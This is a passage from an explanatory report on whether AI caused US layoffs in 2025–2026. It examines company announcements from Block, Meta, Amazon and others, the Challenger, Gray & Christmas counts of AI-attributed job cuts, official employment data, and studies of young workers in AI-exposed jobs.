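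Within a few weeks, Block rehired about four of the people it had laid off, including engineers and recruiters. One said the company had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). They were about 0.1% of those laid off, and Block would probably have needed to rehire far more if AI had failed to do the work.

### Meta and the cost of AI

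Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was cutting jobs while making record profits. It earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg tells Meta employees AI tools are not driving job cuts* (2026). In a memo on April 23, its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, told staff that Meta would lay off 10% of them and leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled. She wrote that this would make the company more efficient and "offset the other investments we're making", according to Wagner and Ford's *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (2026).

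A week later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that the company's two main costs were computing and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. Getting staff to work more efficiently with AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", he said, according to Allwork.Space's *CEO Zuckerberg Admits Meta Cut Jobs To Fund AI Push* (2026). However, he added that "we'll see how all this stuff trends".

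The layoffs could pay for only a small part of Meta's AI plans. The day before Zuckerberg spoke, Meta raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026). If each of the 8,000 people cost Meta $500,000 a year, which is a guess, laying them off would save $4 billion a year, less than half of the increase and about 3% of the total forecast.

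Productivity may have mattered more than Zuckerberg admitted. He had said that AI coding tools had helped raise output per engineer by 30% since early 2025. At that rate, 77 engineers could do the work of 100 (100 / 1.3), so Meta could have cut 10% of its engineers and still produced more than in early 2025. But a company with more productive engineers may prefer to keep them and build more, and The Next Web noted that the gains might not yet be large enough to affect staffing decisions.

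Zuckerberg's explanation is less worrying for most workers than Dorsey's, because few employers are building data centers on this scale. Hospitals and school districts, for example, do not have to choose between paying staff and building a $10 billion computing site. But at a company like Meta, even people whose work AI cannot do may lose their jobs if the company would rather spend the money on chips.

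On May 20, Meta carried out the layoffs and moved another 7,000 people to AI projects. Together, these changes affected about a fifth of its staff. Zuckerberg told employees that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026, although Reuters had reported that Meta was planning further deep cuts. *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (Paul, 2026) reports that employees quoted the words "company-wide" and "expect" back at him. In his memo that day, Zuckerberg placed the cuts in the context of a race to lead in AI, in which "success isn't a given" (Fortune, 2026).

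After the poll, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had "made mistakes" in the restructuring and repeated that he planned no more company-wide layoffs that year (Small, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*). He did not withdraw his explanation that the cuts helped pay for AI.

Oracle, which sells business software and computing services, may be a similar case. The Next Web reported at the start of May that Oracle had cut up to 30,000 jobs in March to help fund $156 billion of AI infrastructure. But on June 23, two weeks after the poll, Oracle disclosed that it had cut only 21,000 jobs in the whole year to May 31, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It's Blaming AI*.

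### Reorganizing around AI

Amazon's first round of layoffs, in October 2025, had a looser link to AI. Its head of personnel, Beth Galetti, told staff that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" because AI was letting companies innovate much faster, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Lays Off 14,000 Corporate Staff*. She did not say that AI would do the work of the 14,000 people. They made up about 4% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees, according to ABC7 News' *Amazon cuts 14,000 corporate jobs as spending on artificial intelligence accelerates*.

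Computer Weekly (2025) linked the cuts to AI more strongly, writing that Galetti had said Amazon's AI investments "prompted and enabled" them. But in the sentence it quoted from her message, she listed reducing bureaucracy, removing layers and moving resources to Amazon's "biggest bets".

Reporters had reason to suspect that AI played a larger role, because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned in June 2025 that AI tools and agents would lead to more corporate job cuts, particularly by automating routine tasks. But that was a prediction, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which reported it, also described the October layoffs as partly a correction for over-hiring during the pandemic. Amazon had also made cuts on this scale before AI could have done much of the work, laying off 27,000 people between late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

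CFO Dive reported that the network equipment maker Cisco announced 4,000 job cuts in May 2026 as it focused more on AI. Meta transferred 7,000 employees as it also reorganized around AI, but they kept jobs at the company.

This kind of cut matters to other workers mainly if they work on something their employer no longer considers important. Two programmers with the same skills can face very different risks if one works on an AI product and the other on an older one. The company may also hire for the new work, so its total staff can fall by much less than the number of people it lays off. Even Block expected to keep hiring salespeople and AI engineers after cutting more than 40% of its workforce.

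### Cuts that only reporters linked to AI

When Amazon announced another 16,000 layoffs in January 2026, Galetti again gave organizational reasons. She told staff that Amazon was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and that some teams had not finished their changes in October (Amazon, 2026). The two rounds totaled 30,000 jobs, the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history, according to *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (Soper and Bishop, 2026). That was almost 9% of its corporate staff but about 2% of all its employees, most of whom do not work in offices.

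The Washington Examiner headlined its story *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*, which is a different reason from the one Galetti gave staff. The headline may be right about the money, since Amazon was spending heavily on AI. The story also mentioned Amazon's efforts to replace more than half a million jobs with robots, but these layoffs were of corporate employees.

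Microsoft made its reductions through voluntary buyouts, not layoffs. On the same day as Meta's memo, it offered them to US employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70, with some exceptions for senior and sales staff. The reporters, Wagner and Ford, linked the offer to the cost of AI. Microsoft's head of personnel, Amy Coleman, wrote about speed and simplicity in the parts of her memo that they quoted, and did not mention AI there. The age and service requirement was also unrelated to whether AI could do a person's job.

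The reporting also inflated the numbers. The Next Web wrote that Meta and Microsoft had together announced 23,000 job reductions in a single week. That total seems to combine Meta's 8,000 layoffs, the only forced departures, with its 6,000 unfilled openings and the 8,750 Microsoft employees who could apply for a buyout.

A memorable quotation can also lead people to keep linking a company's job cuts to AI. In August 2026, Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, cut 133 jobs in California and Washington state. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) quoted Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, in its full headline as saying "I need less heads". The quotation alone does not show that AI replaced those 133 people.

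A layoff that only reporters have linked to AI gives workers elsewhere no new information about what AI can do. It can still frighten them, because few readers will check the company's memo.

### How far to trust the explanations

Job-cut announcements are good evidence of the date and size of a cut, and often of its cost, because a listed company takes a legal risk if it misstates these to investors. Block, for example, estimated that its layoffs would cost $450 million to $500 million. The reason for a cut is much harder to check, because it depends on what executives were thinking and what they would have done without AI.

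Executives also have a stake in how investors react to layoffs. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after Dorsey attributed its job cuts to AI. Intuit's fell nearly 5% on the morning of May 20, after news of its layoffs but before its results, according to Allwork.Space (2026). The comparison is weak because Block had also raised its profit forecast. Still, by May, Intuit's executives had seen how well investors received Block's AI explanation, and they rejected that explanation for their own layoffs, which makes their denial somewhat more believable.

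Companies can also benefit from denying that AI caused layoffs. Before Meta's layoffs, employees were angry about a program that recorded their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI agents. Some put up flyers for a petition against it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Zuckerberg would have made them angrier by saying that such agents were about to replace their colleagues. Whatever the real reason for the layoffs, he needed employees' cooperation to build the agents.

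Few respondents in the June poll are likely to have lost a job in these cuts. Amazon, Block, Cisco, Intuit, Meta and Oracle together cut about 70,000 jobs worldwide. Even if all those workers were American, they would make up about one in 4,000 US adults, or roughly one person in the poll's sample of 4,531. Nearly everyone else had only heard about the "wave" in the news or from people they knew.

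Company announcements also leave out people who lose work without a memo or a securities filing. Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, told Reuters that she had recently lost a job writing letters to government officials in support of particular policies. She suspected AI had played a part but did not know for certain.

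## How many layoffs are attributed to AI, and whether AI is the cause

News reports usually take their counts of jobs lost to AI from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by reason. AI first appeared among the reasons in May 2023, with 3,900 cuts (Shin, *The A.I. job culling has already begun*, 2023).

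Challenger, Gray & Christmas released its May 2026 figures on Thursday, June 4, the second day of interviewing for the June poll. According to its *Challenger Report* (2026) for May, employers announced 97,006 job cuts that month, and 38,579 of them (40%) were AI-attributed layoffs, the highest monthly AI figure so far. AI-attributed layoffs are job cuts for which the employer, or a body counting layoffs, gives AI as a reason. Anyone who answered the poll later that week could have seen the headlines, but the topline does not give results by day.

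| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5 |
| January–May 2026 | 87,714 | 397,755 | 22 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40 |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31 |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33 |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28 |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21 |

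The November total comes from the firm's latest report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), and the AI figures for that month come from a Chinese news story, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The AI figures for June and for August to October are differences between the firm's running totals, so they could be wrong if the firm revised earlier months.

AI's share of cuts rose a little less steeply than the table suggests. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) links 314,729 of the 2025 cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Without those cuts, AI's share that year would have been about 6%.

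The monthly figures are uneven. Employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October 2025, more than half of that year's AI-attributed total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). In December 2025, they attributed 142. CFi.CN reports that the figure for November 2026 was more than 16 times October's, which implies that October's was at most about 1,300. A few big employers can evidently make a month's figure high or low, as Amazon alone announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025.

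### How the firm decides that AI is the reason

HR Dive (2025) reported that the firm works from public statements and government filings. The firm seems to assign each cut a single reason, since the 28 categories in its table for 2025 add up to the year's total. It would therefore have to choose one when an employer gives several, as Intuit did in May. The May report does not list the companies included in the AI figure, so readers cannot tell whether the figure counts Intuit's 3,000 layoffs, which the company's chief executive said had nothing to do with AI.

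Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July separates job cuts attributed to AI from those where the employer mainly blames new technology and only alludes to AI, which it labels "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The payments company Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its staff in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and the firm attributed those cuts to AI. It used the "possibly AI" label for 12 nursing positions that Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading.

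Montefiore may well be the clearer case of displacement, meaning jobs lost because AI does the work. The hospital bought a product, and the people who had done that kind of work lost their positions. Visa had only said that AI would change how it worked. But the firm sorts cuts by the reasons employers give, and of the two, only Visa named AI.

The AI category also includes jobs that AI has not taken over. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told IT Brew for *AI* (2026) that some tech companies were replacing jobs directly, while others were shrinking parts of the business they cared less about to move towards AI. In 2024, the category already covered cuts that freed up money to hire people with AI experience, according to Fortune (2024). Challenger said of the cuts announced in April 2026 that money for tech jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves,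 according to JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026). By that standard, the count should include Meta's layoffs, which its chief executive linked to the cost of computing, as well as Block's.

The 38,579 figure counts the job cuts announced in May for which AI was the main stated reason, whether as a replacement for staff, a competing expense or a new line of business. It therefore doesn't show how many people's work AI took over that month.

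### Announcements and actual layoffs

Counts of announced layoffs give early figures because companies often announce cuts weeks or months before people leave. Outsiders rarely learn exactly who left and when. But companies change their plans, so announced cuts may happen at once, later or never, and they can include open positions that a company will no longer fill (CME Group, 2025). Some of the people counted take early retirement offers.

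Layoff announcements can include cuts planned for years later. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, the most since at least 2012. Blumenfeld also reports 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The company's plan therefore probably accounts for most of both figures.

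CFi.CN describes the plan as automation, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger said consumer products makers were now among those citing AI. If Challenger's firm counted the plan under AI, more than half of November's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts may be jobs that will disappear over about four years. The plan's 15,000 cuts would average about 310 a month over that period.

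The federal government counts layoffs after they happen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers each month about "layoffs and discharges", which its *Job openings unchanged at 7.6 million in May 2026* (2026) defines as involuntary separations that the employer initiates. They include people fired for poor work as well as people whose jobs disappear. There were 1.7 million in May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Set beside the AI-attributed cuts for the same month:

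38,579 / 1,700,000 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May equal about one in 44 of the layoffs and discharges in the federal figure. All the cuts they announced that month, for any reason, equal 5.7% of it. May was also an exceptional month. From January to November, AI-attributed cuts averaged about 12,900 a month, or roughly 0.8% of layoffs and discharges if those stayed near 1.6 or 1.7 million.

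These ratios show the scale only roughly, because they compare announced cuts with actual job losses. Most cuts announced in May took effect later, and some never will. But even if every AI-attributed cut had happened in the month it was announced, more than 97% of the people who lost their jobs in May would have lost them without their employer publicly blaming AI.

Announced job cuts are also a poor guide to whether layoffs are rising. Between May and October 2026, announced cuts fell by more than half, from 97,006 to 43,994, while layoffs and discharges fell only from 1.7 million to 1.6 million, according to Advisor Perspectives' *JOLTS and the Business Cycle*. In the first ten months of 2025, announced cuts were 65% higher than a year earlier, but actual layoffs stayed low, at least until a government shutdown interrupted the official data that fall, Carrier Management (2025) reported.

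### Are companies using AI as a cover?

AI washing means attributing job cuts to AI when they have other main causes. Critics of the layoff announcements suspect that companies are cutting jobs because they hired too many people, their business is weak, or they need money for AI but would rather say that AI has made them efficient.

Companies have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, though that doesn't show that any particular company has done so. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said that naming AI in an announcement can win over investors while putting off current and future employees, and that employers had gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. Block's share price jumped when it named AI. A company that admits it hired badly or is losing customers can expect a less favorable response.

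There is some evidence of over-hiring in technology, the industry that cites AI most. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts from January to November 2026, 26% of the total and far more than any other industry. At the end of 2025, Andy Challenger blamed the industry's layoffs on its rapid turn to AI and a decade of over-hiring. Both causes can apply to the same company, but his firm's table records only one.

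The firm's totals give another reason to be suspicious of the AI attributions. The firm considers 2024 a better year for comparison than 2025, because 2025 included the federal cuts. Employers announced 385,859 cuts from January to May 2024 and 397,755 in the same months of 2026, an increase of only 3%. They attributed 87,714 of the 2026 cuts to AI, compared with 16,989 in all of 2023 and 2024 together. Cuts for all other reasons must therefore have fallen by at least 58,800 between the two five-month periods.

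If AI had simply added to the usual layoffs, the total should have risen by far more than 3%. Either other causes of layoffs happened to ease just as AI began to eliminate jobs, or employers attributed to AI cuts they would once have called restructuring or cost-cutting. The second explanation seems likely for a good part of the rise in layoffs attributed to AI, although how much cannot be determined from the totals.

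Some skeptics point to the wider labor market. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that AI replacing workers en masse is not something "we are seeing" in the data (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). The story's headline goes further than she did, with the claim that the labor data "isn't buying" the layoff figures. But 112,713 cuts in seven months would not be mass replacement even if AI had caused every one, and they could be hard to see in a labor market with 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month.

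Perhaps few companies have changed enough to replace many people. Docebo, which sells training software, found that 91% of organizations had not used AI to fundamentally change their workforce, one of its executives told IT Brew. Docebo profits when employers feel behind on AI, and the finding is weak evidence about the number of layoffs, since a few large companies can account for most of them. But it suggests that Block's claim to need 40% fewer people is unusual.

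AI-attributed job cuts fell by more than 95% between May and October 2026, even though AI tools did not get worse. Such swings are weaker evidence against AI as the cause than they appear. A company whose tools improve gradually may still cut staff all at once, after a budget review or a change of strategy, so the monthly figures could be uneven even if AI is replacing workers.

### Are the counts too low?

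Andy Challenger also told Fortune in early 2024 that his firm's figure was "certainly undercounting" the true number of AI-attributed job cuts. The firm had recorded about 4,600 since the previous May, most of them in the first month.

The best evidence of undercounting comes from the first half of 2025. Employers explicitly attributed only 75 job cuts to AI in those six months, but the firm recorded about 20,000 under "technological updates," HR Dive reported. Andy Challenger suspected that some of those were due to AI, because companies were citing "technological updates" more than they had in the past decade.

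Employers then changed how they explained job cuts. Between June and the end of the year, the number attributed to AI rose from 75 to 54,836, while the number attributed to technological updates barely grew, reaching 20,219. It is hard to believe that AI eliminated almost no jobs in the first half of the year and nearly 55,000 in the second, or that other new technology suddenly stopped eliminating any. The two categories together account for about 75,000 cuts in 2025, or 6% of the total, which is a reasonable upper estimate of the cuts that employers linked to AI even loosely.

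The early figures for layoffs attributed to AI were probably too low, as Andy Challenger thought. But if employers became more willing to cite AI in the middle of 2025, part of the growth since then reflects a change in wording, and the figures are not a reliable measure of how fast AI is replacing people.

Health care employers may be similarly reluctant to attribute layoffs to AI. By July 2026, the firm had attributed only 39 health care job cuts to AI, all at a telehealth company in California. Andy Challenger does not expect AI to displace many jobs in health care, but hospitals also have to consider how patients and unions would react to hearing that software had replaced nurses.

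Even if AI had caused all 97,006 job cuts announced in May, including those not attributed to it, they would have equaled less than 6% of that month's layoffs and discharges. A much larger undercount of AI layoffs would have to come from job losses that employers never announce, such as when a small accounting office lets one clerk go.

In May there were about 1.6 million more layoffs and discharges than employers had announced. If AI had caused one in 100 of them, that would be 16,000 people, more than the firm's monthly average for job cuts attributed to AI in 2026. No one knows whether the true share is one in 100 or one in 10,000. The argument over whether Block or Amazon told the truth concerns a small, well-publicized part of the labor market, and there is almost no record of AI's role in the rest.

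An employer can also use AI to avoid hiring. If a company's support team loses ten people a year to other jobs, and AI lets the company stop replacing them, the team shrinks without layoffs. The firm that counts layoffs would include those positions only if the company announced that it was eliminating them. A recent graduate who never gets an interview because of such a decision has lost a chance at a job to AI, but does not appear in any layoff count.

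Hiring data give this idea mixed support. In 2025, employers announced 507,647 planned hires, the fewest since 2010. Through November 2026, hiring plans were up 36% on the year before, so employers did not seem to be giving up on hiring people. Andy Challenger noted in the summer that the demand was in aerospace, energy and manufacturing, "work that happens on a floor rather than a screen", so office hiring could have stayed weak while the total rose. In October, however, job openings jumped in finance and professional services, two fields that Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, describes as vulnerable to AI. The rate of hiring did not rise with them.

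### Official attempts to count

Governments could ask employers directly whether AI contributed to layoffs. Large employers in the United States must give advance notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York added a question to its notice form about whether automation or other new technology was a reason. In the first months after the change, no employer answered yes.

Taken literally, that would mean AI had caused no mass layoffs in New York in that period. But an employer that answers yes on a state form gains none of the benefits of telling investors about AI, and could face questions from unions, reporters and lawmakers. The form also covers only layoffs big enough to require a notice. The no answers are therefore consistent with employers either exaggerating AI's role to investors or playing it down to the state. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements even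 more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect harder to track.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's bill, S. 3319, would instead have the Departments of Labor, Commerce and Education prepare a joint report on AI's effects on the economy and the job market. CFO Dive reported that she cited Block's layoffs in support of her bill. It also described a proposal for an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

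A reporting law would cover companies that never issue a press release about their layoffs, but it would still rely on each employer to give its own reasons. Employers could answer more reliably if the form asked whether software, the remaining staff, a contractor or nobody now does the work. An inspector could check that answer a year later, unlike an executive's motives.

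## What employment data show about AI and jobs

Official employment figures count who has work and who is looking for it, so they do not depend on the reasons employers give for job cuts. They looked healthy when Ipsos ran the June poll. Employers had added 172,000 jobs in May 2026, well above market expectations, and unemployment had been 4.3% since March, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026).

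A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of May's job gain by 43,000, to 129,000, and reported a gain of 57,000 for June, according to MNI's *US Employment Report* (2026). The Bureau's latest release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4, shows that employers had 6,000 fewer jobs in November than in October, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4.0%. Economists called the report confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

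The two results come from different surveys. The Bureau asks employers how many jobs they have and asks households who is working or looking for work. The table shows the household results in millions of people aged 16 or over.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 163.8 | 163.6 | −0.1 |
| Unemployed | 7.8 | 6.9 | −0.9 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | 103.1 | 105.3 | +2.2 |

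Unemployment fell over the year even though slightly fewer people had jobs, because the unemployment rate excludes people who are neither working nor looking for work, and their number grew by 2.2 million. The share of people working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If that share had stayed at 62.5%, and all the extra people had been looking for a job, the November unemployment rate would have been about 5.1%.

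That is an extreme case, since many of these people are probably retired or studying. The share has also hardly changed since January, so most of the fall came within about two months. The Bureau normally updates its population estimates around that time of year, so part of the fall may be due to a change in measurement.

### Why the rate can stay steady while some people lose out

If AI had put 400,000 young office workers out of work and they had all kept looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points in a labor force of 170.5 million. It would have risen by less if some had taken other jobs or gone back to college. A change that small is hard to notice in a rate that often moves by 0.1 points from one month to the next.

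Growth in other industries can also make up for losses. Health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2026, almost half of all the jobs the economy gained. Many economists also think the economy now needs far fewer new jobs than before to keep unemployment steady, according to Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed in KATC's *US job market extends winning streak with 172,000 new positions in May* (2026).

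Employers can also shut newcomers out without dismissing anyone. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the bank Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. Low hiring makes a first job hard to find, even when people who already have jobs are unlikely to lose them.

Unemployment among people with at least a bachelor's degree fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year to November, which is hard to reconcile with mass losses of white-collar jobs. But the rate covers only people aged 25 and over, so it excludes most new graduates.

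### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

To find out whether AI is eliminating jobs, researchers usually rank occupations by their exposure to AI, then compare employment in the most exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The less exposed occupations give a rough idea of what would have happened without AI. A recession, for example, would reduce employment in both groups, so comparing them would remove much of its effect.

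The method assumes the two groups would have followed the same path without AI, which may be wrong. The most exposed jobs are largely office jobs, and other things also changed for office workers around 2022. Interest rates rose, technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back, and many people were working from home.

Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure. Some measures are based on judgments about which tasks AI could speed up, and others on records of what people use it for. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own measure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). According to TechInformed, the Bureau warned that the categories are not forecasts and do not separate jobs AI could take over from jobs it could assist. For example, the Bureau expects computers to handle more of the work of customer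 service representatives, but expects employment of data scientists to grow by 35%, partly because of demand for AI systems.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs to AI comes from the payroll company ADP, which serves roughly one in six American workers. In August 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16% in November, using data through September 2025. The latest revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), puts the gap at 19%, using data through June 2026.

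The first two figures adjust for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while the 19% matches a simpler comparison, so the three are not directly comparable. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

The 19% is also not a 19% fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The gap is therefore:

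1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

Nearly half of the gap comes from employment growth in jobs less exposed to AI. Some of that growth may be young people who would otherwise have gone into exposed work. A graduate who becomes a physical therapy aide instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed jobs and raising it in the less exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Increases in young workers leaving or losing their jobs contributed much less. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

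Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version came out. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others blamed over-hiring by technology companies, remote work or distortions from the pandemic. The interest-rate argument is that companies hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive, and rates rose around the time ChatGPT appeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they control for exposure to interest rate increases and remote work, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It was also still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. The position of exposed young workers relative to others had already returned to roughly its earlier level by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction after the pandemic.

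These are good answers, but the 2026 revision also reports several weaknesses. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education. Since graduates do much of the exposed work, anything that hurts young graduates in general could look like an effect of AI. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys.

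The adjustment for firms has also become less reliable. It is meant to remove the effect of a company cutting all kinds of staff, as it might after hiring too many people, so it matters for the over-hiring objection. In the new data, the adjusted estimates still point the same way but depend more on which statistical model is used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

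*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, partly answers the objection about education because it covers only graduates. It found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Computer science is probably among the most exposed majors, so a slump in technology hiring could still explain part of these declines.

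The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. That could reconcile the fall with the ADP data, in which AI has so far had little visible effect on base pay. Employers may be paying new programmers as much as before but hiring fewer of them, so others take worse-paid work elsewhere.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure measures show what AI could do in a job, but not whether the employer uses it. To find out, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, including software developers, office clerks, customer support specialists and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

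They then compared chatbot users with similar workers who did not use chatbots, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but they had already done so before chatbots existed. By the end of 2024, chatbots had made no detectable difference to users' earnings or hours, or to total hours at workplaces that encouraged them. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%.

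The most relevant result for the American debate concerns young workers. Employment of early-career workers fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The margin of error allows for a drop of up to a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs at those workplaces, which were 43% of the total. AI use could therefore explain at most:

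0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The overall decline was about 0.6 points, so chatbot use at these workplaces accounts for less than a quarter of it.

The data stop in December 2024, only two years after ChatGPT's release, and AI tools have become much more capable since, so the data cannot rule out effects of later tools. Humlum and Vestergaard did check the groups most likely to show an early effect. They found no change in earnings among daily users, people who had started using the tools by late 2023, or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. This makes it less likely that effects were already building up in 2024.

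Comparing firms could also miss harm that spreads between them, such as job cuts at a company that doesn't use AI and loses customers to one that does. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of this. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of workers who did not use chatbots said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

A company may also stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work soon, even if it has not started using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such hiring freezes, or the wider economy, could explain the decline in young workers' jobs.

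Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes, but the movers were too few to raise the average for all users. People often change occupations for better pay, so chatbots may not have caused all of the faster growth.

### Effects on the whole job market

In *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* (Brookings, 2025), researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported that the share of all workers in each occupation had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should be shrinking as a share of the total. EIG (2025), a study by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, similarly found no rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, and no sign that they were leaving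 the labor force.

These findings are now more than a year old, and only large changes show up in the occupational mix. A loss of 400,000 young people's jobs would be about a quarter of 1% of employment. The Yale researchers' conclusion that AI had caused no jobs apocalypse is therefore compatible with the gap in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have reached the same conclusion about the economy as a whole.

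As of June 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Over a year, that would be about 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of US employment.

In its December update, Goldman Sachs also found that industries using more AI had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese news story by 赵, reported that the link with job growth had not been statistically significant in October. Because the result became significant within six weeks, it was probably close to the significance threshold both times, so the change should not count for much.

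The link does not prove that AI is the cause. Computing and publishing firms use AI the most, but technology companies also over-hired in the pandemic. In an October memo, however, the bank warned that the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). That spread makes over-hiring in technology a less complete explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that financial employers have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, but does not give a cause.

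AI has also created jobs. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment linked to data centers had grown by 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. It counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI over roughly the same period. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one figure from the other, partly because the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician.

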